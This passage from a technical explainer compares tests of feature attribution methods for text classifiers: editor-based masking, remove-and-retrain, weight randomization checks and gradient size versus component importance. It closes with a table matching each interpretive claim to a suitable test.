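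For the fine-tuned version on SST-2 with the smallest editor, the gradient norm required masking the fewest tokens, 33.5% on average. Erasing one token at a time required 35.5%, gradient × input 40.5%, and Integrated Gradients 45.7%, slightly more than a random ranking at 44.6%. On AG News, all the methods were within two percentage points of random.

Integrated Gradients may have done poorly because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh scale each class's scores to length one before subtracting them. Since each class is scaled separately, shared evidence no longer cancels. In the running example, the scores for complaint are 2.0, 1.5 and 0, with a length of 2.5, and those for question are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5, with a length of 2.12. "Order" then scores 0.80 − 0.94 = −0.14 instead of 0. They treat KernelSHAP, a relative of LIME, in the same way, and it also did about as well as random. They also approximated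 the integral in Integrated Gradients with only five steps, far fewer than the 20 to 300 that the method's inventors recommend.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the editor can rely on the same shortcuts as the classifier. It can also fill the gap left by an unimportant word with a strong one such as "terrible", in which case the test partly measures which gaps are easy to fill.

### Retraining on the edited texts

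Another way to deal with unusual inputs is to train the classifier on them. Remove-and-retrain deletes the highest-scoring features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the attribution is supposed to be. By this standard, many popular methods do worse than random deletion. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues reproduced this result for image classifiers in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026) and argue that the test is at fault.

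Their explanation, which also applies to text, is that negative scores carry information too. Suppose an analyst removes from every message the words that support its class. "Thanks" supports praise and counts against complaint, so the analyst removes it from the praise messages but leaves it in the complaints. In the edited data, "thanks" is now a sign of a complaint, and the new classifier can use it to stay accurate, which makes a correct attribution appear to have missed something.

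Ranking features by the size of their scores, whatever the sign, solves this particular problem. Cai and colleagues also reverse the test by keeping the highest-scoring features and removing the rest. Their fastest version fine-tunes only the final layer of the old model on a tenth of the data, which is about 100 times faster than training a new model. They combine this test with the opposite one, which removes the features with the largest scores first, and measure the gap between the two accuracy curves, where a larger gap is better.

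| Image classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 21.5 | 30.1 |
| SwinT, a transformer | −5.0 | 14.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 30.1 |

As with the planted tokens, a method that works on one architecture can fail on another. Cai and colleagues suspect that on SwinT, most of the Integrated Gradients path crosses a region where the output is flat, or that interacting features cancel each other out.

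Their case for the new tests is partly circular. In the smaller experiments, theory led them to expect Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient, and they treat results that match this ranking as evidence for their tests. The planted tokens in BERT show that theory does not always predict the best method.

Keeping the highest-scoring words in a text can also reveal the predicted class. If an attribution always kept "the" when the classifier predicted complaint and "a" when it predicted question, the retrained final layer could learn to read the class from these words even if the original classifier had ignored both. Retraining the whole network makes the test reflect the original model even less. For a classifier trained with flipping, the analyst would also have to flip the gradients in every retraining, because ordinary training could make the classifier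 use the brand again.

### Randomizing the classifier

If an attribution describes what a classifier has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested this on a BERT sentiment classifier in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. They randomized the weights one layer at a time, from the output down, and compared the Integrated Gradients scores with the original ones after each step.

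For text, the median cosine similarity was close to zero, so the scores had changed almost completely. In the same test on an image classifier, the outlines of the picture stayed visible in the heatmap because Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by the pixel values. With text, the method multiplies the gradients by the embeddings, but it then adds up the products for each token, and positive and negative products mostly cancel. The scores also looked quite different when Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained the classifier on random labels.

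These results are encouraging, but they come from single examples and a set of ten. Crothers and colleagues cite earlier work in which text classifiers with random parameters could produce the same attributions as trained ones.

Passing the check is weak evidence that the attributions describe the model, since randomly chosen scores would also pass. Failing it is more informative. The covariance baseline of GECOBench would fail, because its scores don't depend on the classifier. The check should cover the whole cleaning procedure, including any subtraction, filter or word list. If the same words rank highest when the classifier's weights are random, their ranking comes from the cleaning procedure rather than the classifier.

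### Large gradients and real influence

*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer can make a text classifier's gradients misleading while barely changing its predictions. Gradient size can also be a poor guide to importance in networks that nobody has tampered with.

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists. Each transformer had 20 components, 16 of them attention heads. For each component, he compared the size of the loss gradient at its weights with the accuracy lost when he replaced its output with its average.

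The rank correlation between the two was 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting. It ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across the ten sorting networks. Some components had large gradients but seemed unimportant. Removing one of them from a sorting network lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points, apparently because they could substitute for one another.

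Ye describes the joint effect as 14 times greater than the individual results predict, but this is the ratio of the joint loss to the loss for one component, not to the sum of the losses. The sorting networks had an average of 3.5 attention heads of this kind, so the individual losses would add up to about 11 points. The joint effect is roughly four times that sum, which is still a considerable difference.

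These networks are tiny and process no language, and their gradients are for components rather than words. The correlations are therefore not direct evidence about gradient × input on a BERT classifier. Redundancy does affect words too, however. In "My kettle is broken and faulty", deleting either "broken" or "faulty" may hardly change the prediction because the other word remains. A test that deletes one word at a time would wrongly count high scores for both as errors, so the analyst should also delete words in groups.

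### Matching the test to the claim

The randomization check takes little compute and is a good first step, because an attribution that fails it needs no further testing. After that, the right test depends on what the analyst wants to claim.

| Claim | What to measure | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| These words made the classifier prefer complaint to question | Change in the difference between the two logits when other words replace them | The difference falls no more than after replacing random words |
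| These words made it choose complaint over all other classes | Change in the log-odds of complaint | The log-odds fall no more than after replacing random words |
| The retrained classifier no longer relies on the brand | Its predictions after swapping brand names | Predictions change although brand names score close to zero |
| These words are related to the outcome and are not distractors | Scores on data with known relevant words | Words unrelated to the label score highly |
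| Smoothing removed only noise | How well the scores predict the effect of replacing words, before and after smoothing | The smoothed scores predict it less well |

The analyst should test the first two claims with at least two kinds of replacement. If deletion and an editor lead to opposite conclusions, the test is inconclusive.

A test of a contrastive explanation should measure the difference between the two classes' logits, because the probability of either class also depends on the other classes. In the earlier message "Refund my missing order, thanks", the word "missing" scores 0 for complaint against question. Deleting it lowers the probability of complaint from 62% to 55% because praise becomes more likely, but the difference between the complaint and question logits stays at 0.5. The score of 0 is therefore correct, though a test of complaint's probability would count it as a mistake.

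If a method retrains the classifier, its attributions need to be tested on the retrained version. Good results for Integrated Gradients on the ordinary version do not show that it works on the retrained one, since even BERT and RoBERTa can give very different results on the same test. Before training with flipped gradients, an analyst can add a token to the data that determines the label, then confirm that the trained classifier relies on the token and check whether the attribution ranks it first. If it does not, the attribution method fails for this classifier, even if its word lists look clean.

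Agreement with human expectations measures plausibility, not faithfulness. If a classifier relies on "Acme", a faithful attribution will look wrong to a reader who expects words like "leaking". A filter that hides the brand name makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful. "Beautiful" is a plausible reason for a positive rating, but masking it in the earlier example lowered the probability only from 99.1% to 97.6%. Readers' judgments therefore cannot show whether an attribution is faithful. If the claim is that an explanation helps people predict what the model will do, the analyst can test that directly, as Yin and Neubig did with their ten students. The explanation fails this test if people predict no better with it than without it.
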